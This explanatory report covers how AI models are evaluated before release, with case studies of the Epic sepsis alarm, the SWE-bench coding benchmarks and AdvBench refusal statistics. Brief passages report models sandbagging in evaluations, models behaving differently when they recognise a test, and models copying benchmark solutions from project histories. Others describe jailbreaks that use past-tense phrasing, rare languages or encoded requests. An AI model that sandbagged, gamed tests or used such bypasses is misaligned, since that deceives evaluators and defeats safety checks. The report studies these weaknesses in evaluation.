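# Testing AI models before release: benchmark validity, deployment risk and unknown downstream uses

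## Testing before release: terms, and an example from a hospital

AI companies test their models before release to find out what the models can do, how they tend to behave and whether the protections around them work. Companies and governments then use the results to decide whether a model should be released, to whom and with what restrictions. But a model's performance in tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the research to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this the "evaluation gap".

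The gap has several causes. A test may measure the wrong thing, be too small to catch a rare failure, or leave out the people who will use the product. It may also be run on a different version of the model from the one the public gets, which is easy to overlook without some idea of how these products are made.

### From one model to many products

A model is a trained network, in effect a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes instructions, tools, filters and monitoring. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content processing and web access.

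Bengio and colleagues divide building a system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. They then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge. In post-training they refine the model, partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data to change what the model does. During system integration they add the filters, tools and interface. They then deploy the product. After that, they monitor how people use it and issue updates.

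Developers test the model throughout much of this sequence. During post-training, they alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so much of the testing is done on a model that is still changing and is not yet part of a product. These results may not carry over to the finished system. For example, a filter may block harmful text that the bare model would have produced, while a web browser or permission to run code may let the system do things the bare model could not.

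A model seldom ends up in just one finished system. Another company can connect to it over the internet and build a customer-service chatbot with its own instructions and customers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and alter it. Each product is a new system, and the model's developer may have tested none of them. Bengio and colleagues note that applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models. They say this makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult and lets a single fault spread to every product built on the same model.

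### What the tests are, and what they are for

An evaluation is any planned test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is a measure meant to keep a system from causing harm, such as a filter on its outputs or training that makes the model refuse certain requests.

Much evaluation uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. One example is GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. Because the tasks and scoring stay the same, anyone can compare two models, or this year's model with last year's. But once most models score near the top of a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish them.

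Red-teaming is a looser method, in which people or programs search for ways to make a model fail or cause harm and adapt the search as they learn about the system. According to Bengio and colleagues, what a red team finds depends on its make-up and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. Finding no problems does not show that a model has none, especially if the team had little time or limited access.

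Tests also differ in whether they measure a capability, which is what a model can do when pushed to do its best, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent letter but almost never write one for its users. Someone worried about fraudsters needs to know about the capability, because a fraudster will push the model, while someone worried about a chatbot that flatters its users needs to know about the propensity. Capabilities are hard to rule out because performance depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and on the examples the tester chose. A model that fails a task today may pass it tomorrow with a better prompt or more computing time.

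Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so neither a capability nor a propensity is a risk by itself. To estimate risk from a test score, evaluators also need to know who will use the system and how often, what could prevent a bad output from causing injury, and how bad the injury would be. Most test scores include none of this information. A model that often recommends mediocre restaurants poses less risk than one that occasionally gets the dose of a heart drug wrong, even though the first has a higher error rate.

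### From a sample to future use

Developers cannot test a model on everything people will ask of it, so before release they test it on a sample of tasks and infer how it will perform in future use. This inference holds only if the measure is valid, the sample is large enough, and the test conditions are similar to the conditions of use.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it is said to measure. For example, someone would have to show that a medical exam measures the ability to advise a frightened person, and not only the ability to pass medical exams. The sample size needed depends on how often the failure in question happens. A few hundred trials can give a fair estimate of an error that happens one time in ten, but almost no information about one that happens one time in 100,000. The likeness between test and use is a matter of external validity,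 the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and conditions.

Meeting one of these requirements does not make up for failing another. A test with half a million cases but the wrong definition of success measures the wrong thing very precisely. Something close to this happened with a hospital alarm, which operates in a far simpler setting than a chatbot.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

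Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released a model whose only purpose was to predict sepsis. It computes each patient's risk every 15 minutes so that staff can act early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

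Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC measures discrimination. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the alarm against 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. The alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, was 33%. Yet it went off in 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about 12% of those alerts concerned a patient with sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. The alarm was also little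 help in the cases it did catch, because clinicians had given antibiotics in time anyway in all but 183 of them.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the wide gap between the two sets of figures to different definitions of sepsis and its onset in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

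Both the yardstick and the hospital had changed, and we cannot tell from the two AUC figures alone how much each change contributed. Later work shows that the hospital matters a good deal. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of this first version and got an AUC of 0.65. One of the three covered nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

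All these results concern version 1. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson fairly objected that the pooled studies dealt largely with first-generation models. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each health system can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 at the same sites. This time, the external results supported the developer's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

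Version 2 still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 individual alerts for each case that followed within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At Michigan, the test excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

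Even when the purpose of a test is settled, the result depends on how the outcome is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 at nine hospitals and hid its scores from clinicians so that the alarm could not influence treatment. They compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one researchers mostly use, and 0.94 under one derived from hospital quality reporting. The AUC also depended on the mix of patients. Under the research definition, it fell from 0.89 for everyone to 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the full sample were emergency patients who went home, and most of them were presumably easier to tell from septic patients than admitted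 patients without sepsis were.

The dispute has since extended to Epic's separate sepsis model for children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study at eight New York sites in which this model detected 36% of 189 cases. Epic responded that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis than the model does.

### When nobody knows what the model is for

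Everyone in the sepsis dispute knew what the alarm was supposed to do. A hospital could compare the model's scores with its own patients' records, retrain the model and pick a threshold. The developer of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, lacks much of what made testing the sepsis model possible.

A model has more than one population of users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients who were more or less vulnerable because of circumstances such as debt, illness or isolation. Another model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the person asking and once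 with a profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. Because real users might mention their circumstances, the researchers also tried adding up to five personal details to each question, but this did not fully close the gap.

The exact numbers deserve little weight because a model did the rating, the researchers did not check its ratings against a panel of human experts on any scale, and nobody acted on the advice. But the drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both subjects, so a safety score for an average user may not describe any real person.

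There is also no single measure of how bad an error is. A hospital can weigh a missed case against a false alarm and set its threshold to match, but when someone asks a model which household chemicals are dangerous together, the effect of a refusal depends on who is asking. It is a small nuisance to a curious student, a real loss to a parent who has just mixed two of them, and a benefit if the person means harm. Much useful knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, and people may ask for it in the same words whatever their purpose. Any fixed rule about how often a model should refuse therefore rests on a guess about who is asking.

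Testers often have no correct output to compare a model's output with, as when a chatbot advises someone who wonders whether to leave a marriage or take a second mortgage. The sepsis researchers could argue about definitions, but once they had chosen one, they could find the answer for each patient in the record. Without such answers, testers rely on the judgement of human or machine raters, so the results also depend on the quality of the raters.

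In practice, developers test models on stand-ins for real use. They choose tasks that look representative, or they use threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a particular harm could come about and then testing for those steps. This is reasonable, and it is hard to see an alternative. But each stand-in depends on an assumption about how the model will be used, and that assumption can be wrong even when the test result is correct.

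### Three limits of testing

Bengio and colleagues group the weaknesses of current evaluations into three limits. One concerns measurement. Many benchmarks fail to capture the capability they are supposed to assess. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model can often reach the right option by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores also rise when the test questions appear in the training data (contamination). Scores can also be too low, because some models in experiments have performed below their real ability during evaluations (sandbagging). Certain dangerous capabilities are hard to test directly because a faithful test would have the model carry out part of the dangerous work.

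Benchmark performance also does not reliably predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, confirming users' mistaken beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals, so a company that made this change to please its customers and reran its usual benchmarks would have seen little cause for concern. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently as a result.

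Even if every benchmark were sound, testing before release could not anticipate every way in which a system will fail, because people put general-purpose systems to too many uses. Researchers got past the safety training of some models by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. Safeguards can also fail when a request is in a language that is rare in the training data. A tester who had thought of either method could have checked for it in an afternoon. In older safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability before anyone may use it. Bengio and colleagues write that, for general-purpose AI, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

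## SWE-bench: how a coding benchmark lost its validity

Coding seems like one of the easier abilities to test, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. From 2024, AI companies measured it largely with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI had helped create. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. In its view, a higher score no longer meant that a model was better at software development, so the benchmark had lost its construct validity.

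### How a task is built

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. When people notice a fault in an open-source project, they post a description of it, called an issue. A programmer then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, often with new tests, short programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should. If the project's maintainers approve the fix, they merge it into the project.

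The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one test failed before and passed after, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests or the human solution. The code averages 438,000 lines, of which the human programmer typically changed a few dozen. The grader then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus older tests that check whether the model's edit broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

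SWE-bench evaluates every fix a model proposes using tests that programmers added to pull requests to check their own fixes. Those tests may refer to functions or error messages that nobody else would have chosen.

### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities, as one sign of how well a model could act on its own. A score that is too low is a serious error for that purpose, because it can hide an ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a task that could cause such an error, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The reported bug was that the library ignored a setting named "copy". To pass, a model had to make the library print a warning with the exact wording the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see.

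To weed out such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers review a random sample of 1,699. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped the task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more, or flagged another major problem. Reviewers faulted the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%, and OpenAI removed 68.3% overall. It then picked 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

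GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new selection was somewhat easier, but scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The reviewers estimated that a developer could finish 196 of the 500 remaining tasks in under 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take over an hour. OpenAI already warned that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the tasks.

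### Correct answers that failed

By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. When scores level off near the top of a benchmark (saturation), the models may have stopped improving, or they may have already passed every task that can be passed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers tried to find out which by re-examining the tasks that a model kept failing.

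An audit of SWE-bench covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks to be seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the issue did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the issue did not request. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

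One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For example, the diagram didn't show that a variable had been marked as text. The person who originally fixed this wrote a helper function and happened to name it `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name before they run any checks. If a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_hint`, or in no separate function, the diagram comes out as the user asked, but the model fails because the tests stop with an import error before checking the diagram.

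A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has the opposite problem of testing too much. The original pull request fixed three issues in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% is a share of the hard tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied it to all 500. Because OpenAI sampled tasks that a model had failed, the engineers would mostly have found faults that lower scores. They would seldom have seen tasks with tests so weak that wrong answers pass.

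If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to a comparison in R&D World (2026), so it must have passed well over half of them. It may have worked out some of the missing details from conventions in the surrounding code, the engineers may have been too quick to call tasks nearly impossible, or the model may have seen the answers. Whatever the reason, the benchmark is no longer much use for comparing the best models. In the same comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, a difference of two or three tasks.

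### Remembered answers

Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the issues, code and fixes are all public, and developers train their models on public code. Contamination also makes the unfair tests more misleading, because scores on those tasks then depend more on memory than on skill. A model that has memorized the human fix can name its function `get_annotation`, while an equally good programmer who has never seen the fix would not know to use that name.

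OpenAI noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and that it was introduced around version 4.1, a detail found in Django's release notes.

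OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the description, human fix and tests for each task, and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could have learned only in training. It could change its approach after each answer. A separate model graded how much task-specific information came out, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions.

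All three models reproduced material from the benchmark. Given part of a sentence from one issue, GPT-5.2 supplied the right class, the right method and the exact condition that the human programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the corrected code, including line numbers, from only a task's identification number.

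These examples show that each model had seen at least some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many or estimate how many points the exposure added to any model's score. A model may also recite a fix when questioned without using it when it sees only the issue. The solved "impossible" tasks are better evidence that memory affected scores, and OpenAI says more generally that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

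The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to retire the benchmark, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores. However, OpenAI also found evidence of contamination in its own model, and it published the prompts.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had tried to prevent contamination and unfair tests. They took 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Some of the code was public, under licences they expected to deter companies from training on it, and the rest was private code they bought from startups. They published 731 tasks and kept 858 secret for later checks. For the 276 tasks based on private code, they released only the scores. They excluded very small edits, so the average human fix was 107 lines across four files. To avoid failures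 like the one in pylint, they added a list of requirements to each task and, where it mattered, the names the tests would look for.

The new benchmark was much harder at first. According to Scale Labs, GPT-5 had the top score at launch, 23.3%, while most leading models were scoring over 70% on Verified. Within eight months the top score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%.

Better models account for only part of that rise. A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and submit its work. A later version of the paper by Deng and colleagues reports a score of 41.8% for GPT-5, on a high setting, on the same public tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, compares two scaffolds. GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher with OpenAI's own scaffold than with a plain command line,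 while for GPT-5.4 the difference was about 4 points.

Some scaffolds also let models cheat by searching a project's stored history, which can contain the fix that the task asks for, or by finding the repaired code online. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find ways around these restrictions. In June 2026 the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Choosing code with restrictive licences did not prevent this, because a model can copy an answer it never trained on.

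In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect, based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken this way, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

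Many of the faults were familiar. Some tests were too strict or enforced requirements that the instructions left out, and some instructions contradicted the tests. The Decoder reports that in one task from the OpenLibrary project, the instructions specified a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

But the auditors also found weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Some flaws in SWE-bench Pro therefore lower scores while others raise them. These errors need not cancel out, and they may favor a careless model over a careful one, so adding a fixed correction can't repair the published scores.

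Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, had reached a similar view in May. It reviewed a sample of attempts on SWE-bench Pro and found that the automatic grader was wrong on about a third of them, VentureBeat reported. Datacurve's figure is a share of attempts and OpenAI's is a share of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. Datacurve had something to gain from the result, but OpenAI, which had publicly recommended the benchmark, reached much the same conclusion.

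### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even if every test were fair, code could pass them all and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something that no test covers. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark and had them review 296 AI-written changes as they would in ordinary work. Five models wrote these changes, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written the code.

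The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, although the project had originally accepted all of them, evidently because reviewers differ or standards change. METR therefore used 68% as its baseline. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic grader. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

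Reviewers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. Failures to fix the problem are the most damaging for the benchmark, because its tests are supposed to catch them. The later Claude models did better on quality, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse than the Anthropic models.

METR cautioned that the result does not show that models are incapable of writing acceptable code, because the models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. METR found signs that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance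 when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

METR assumed that any change the automatic grader rejected was bad, and checked this on 31 rejected changes covering 27 issues. Maintainers would have accepted a rejected change for only one issue. OpenAI's first audit, by contrast, had found unfair tests in most of its 138 hard tasks. The samples were different, and METR's was very small, but OpenAI was also counting tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not they had done so. If the models' solutions to a task were wrong anyway, an unfair test would not have rejected a correct one. OpenAI's count of flawed tasks therefore does not measure how many correct solutions the benchmark rejected.

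The models in METR's study are now old. Newer ones have been tested on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark by the data company Snorkel that scores each solution both on whether it works and on whether it is well designed. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 had the most working solutions, at 56.8%, but only 15.9% also met the design standard. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 46.5% and 29.1%, which put it in first place. The design score relies partly on an automated judge, so it has a validity problem of its own. But the gap between passing tests and writing good code clearly persists in newer models, and it can be large enough to change which model ranks first.

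### How common the faults are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, examined 445 language model benchmarks to see how common weaknesses like SWE-bench's are. The researchers started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed these down with keywords, an AI filter and manual checks, and had 29 experts assess those that remained.

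A benchmark's construct validity can fail at any of four points: the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the answers and the claims its makers base on the results. For SWE-bench, the phenomenon is skill at software engineering, the task is to resolve a GitHub issue and the metric is the share of tasks on which all tests pass. OpenAI's audits found faults in the metric and in the wording of the tasks. METR showed that the usual claim went too far, because a solution can pass the tests without resolving the issue to a maintainer's satisfaction.

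Bean and colleagues found that about 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 38% reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which raises the risk of contamination. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers of the others could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

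These are counts of what researchers did and reported. A benchmark may be sound even if its makers never argued for its validity, and the review doesn't show how many of the 445 would fail an audit like OpenAI's. Usually one main reviewer assessed each article, and when two people assessed the same one, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which include some of the most widely used. SWE-bench would have looked better than most by these measures, because its tasks came from real work and it had a clear definition of success. It still lost its validity, so realistic tasks are evidently not enough to keep a benchmark valid.

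Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define precisely the phenomenon they want to measure and keep other abilities from affecting the score, for example by checking whether a model failed a question only because it got the answer format wrong. They should choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability, and say what they took from older datasets and what problems came with it. They should prepare for contamination by keeping some questions secret, and use statistics to compare models. They should also study the errors that models make and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

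The advice to study errors applies most directly here. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, the test is faulty. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified this way, but it published the audit 18 months after releasing the benchmark, when companies had already been competing over the scores for some time.

The review applies its advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The example shows that a benchmark can be valid for a narrow claim but not for a broader one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They are less confident that a GSM8K score measures logical reasoning in general.

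### What benchmarks are still good for

Benchmark scores still have some value. The rise from 1.96% in 2023 to over 90% in 2026 is far too large for flawed tests and leaked answers to explain it all, and METR says that benchmarks still carry information and can help people compare models. Benchmarks are also easy to repeat, whereas recruiting maintainers to judge every new model would be slow, and maintainers' standards vary, as the 68% baseline shows.

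Comparing several benchmarks can also expose a bad one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that, in psychological testing, tests of the same ability should give related results (convergent validity), and those results should be less closely related to results on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's coding index. A gap that large is a reason to check the test as well as the model. The index's ranking also depended on which tests it included: when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, the same system's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Opus 4.8.

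DeepSWE's 113 tasks are newly written, and they separate the leading models more clearly than SWE-bench Pro did. Keeping tasks secret can also limit contamination. Morph, a commercial site that tracks coding scores, reported in September 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's own SWE-bench Pro rankings on both the public tasks (61.5%) and those from private code (51.5%). The private code may be harder, so the ten-point gap is not a measure of contamination, but it is reassuring that the same model came first on both. Developers have reported their own SWE-bench Pro scores as high as 89.9%, which is another reason to compare only models tested under the same conditions. However, outsiders cannot inspect secret tasks. OpenAI was able to find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because Scale AI had published 731 of its tasks.

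AI has also reduced the human work that such inspections require. In 2024 OpenAI needed 93 developers to screen SWE-bench by hand. By 2026 its agents could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study failed attempts, so a researcher only had to review their summaries. Human engineers agreed with the agents' classification of the faults in 74% of cases. However, the agents were more lenient than the engineers, and the two disagreed most about weak tests, which give models credit for unfinished work.

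## No failures in 520 prompts: what that shows about rare harms

SWE-bench counts successes, but many safety tests count failures, and developers hope to see zero. One of the most widely used is AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. For *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues wrote 50 such requests and had an uncensored language model produce more in the same style. If a new model refuses all 520, it may never give a harmful answer, or it may do so too rarely for 520 prompts to reveal it.

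### The 3/n bound

Let p be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to a prompt. If the answers are independent, the chance that all n of them are safe is (1 − p)^n. With 520 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time would show no failures in only 0.5% of tests, while one that fails 0.1% of the time would show none in 59%. A test with no failures is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

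Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the failure rate p that would produce no failures in n prompts 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. For 520 prompts, that is 0.58%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 0.57%, or one in 174, and traces the 3/n rule to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA.

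This is a 95% upper confidence bound. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

A failure rate of 0.58% would mean about 5.8 million harmful answers per billion requests. The true rate could be zero, but the test cannot rule out one this high. Much lower rates matter too, since people send language models billions of requests a day. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests would pass this test 99.5% of the time, then give about 10,000 harmful answers per billion requests.

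### When the bound fails

Multiplying the bound by the number of requests makes sense only if the test prompts are like a random sample of those requests. A model might refuse every harmful request in plain English but comply with any request written in a simple code. It would pass AdvBench, even with a million more plain-English prompts added, but would fail every time someone used the code.

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but only 0.06 with the real queries. A low score is expected, since most people do not ask chatbots for anything harmful, and it suggests that applying the bound to all requests may greatly overstate the number of harmful answers. A comparison with requests from people who do mean harm would be more useful, but Kaur knows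 of no large public collection of them. *Intent Laundering* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the benchmark prompts resemble such requests. The prompts are full of phrases such as "commit identity theft", which even unskilled criminals would seldom use, so a model might pass by reacting to the wording.

The prompts are also not independent. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 520 prompts. If a model always treated different phrasings of a request alike, the test would amount to 58 trials and the bound would rise to about 5%. The effective number of trials is probably between 58 and 520. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of nine and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench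 would be equivalent to about 290 independent prompts, and the bound would be roughly 1%.

Testers also have to say what they are counting. Anthropic reported four failures in 328 prompts for Claude 2, but it had drawn five answers to each prompt. Kaur points out that these figures can therefore be used to estimate how many prompts can cause a failure, but not how many answers are harmful, which is what users would experience. Likewise, an expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run only one trial.

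Finally, harmful answers have to be recognised, and testers usually leave this to another program. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 answers, which two older Llama models had given to AdvBench prompts under attack. A researcher judged 48 of the answers harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed three of these, and HarmBench's own grader missed 21. Depending on the grader, the measured share of harmful answers from a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

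If a grader caught only 27 of 48 harmful answers and missed the same share elsewhere, the bound for a clean AdvBench result would rise from 0.57% to about 1%. The missed answers may also be concentrated in one kind of harm. On the newer Llama model, 14 of the 16 harmful answers that HarmBench's grader missed were responses to requests for misinformation. Adding prompts would not reveal a kind of harm that the grader consistently overlooks. These counts rest on one person's labels, and others might have labeled some answers differently.

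### How far a clean result should change a belief

The bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean result. Kaur asks how much that result should shift someone's belief between two possible rates. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a clean result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

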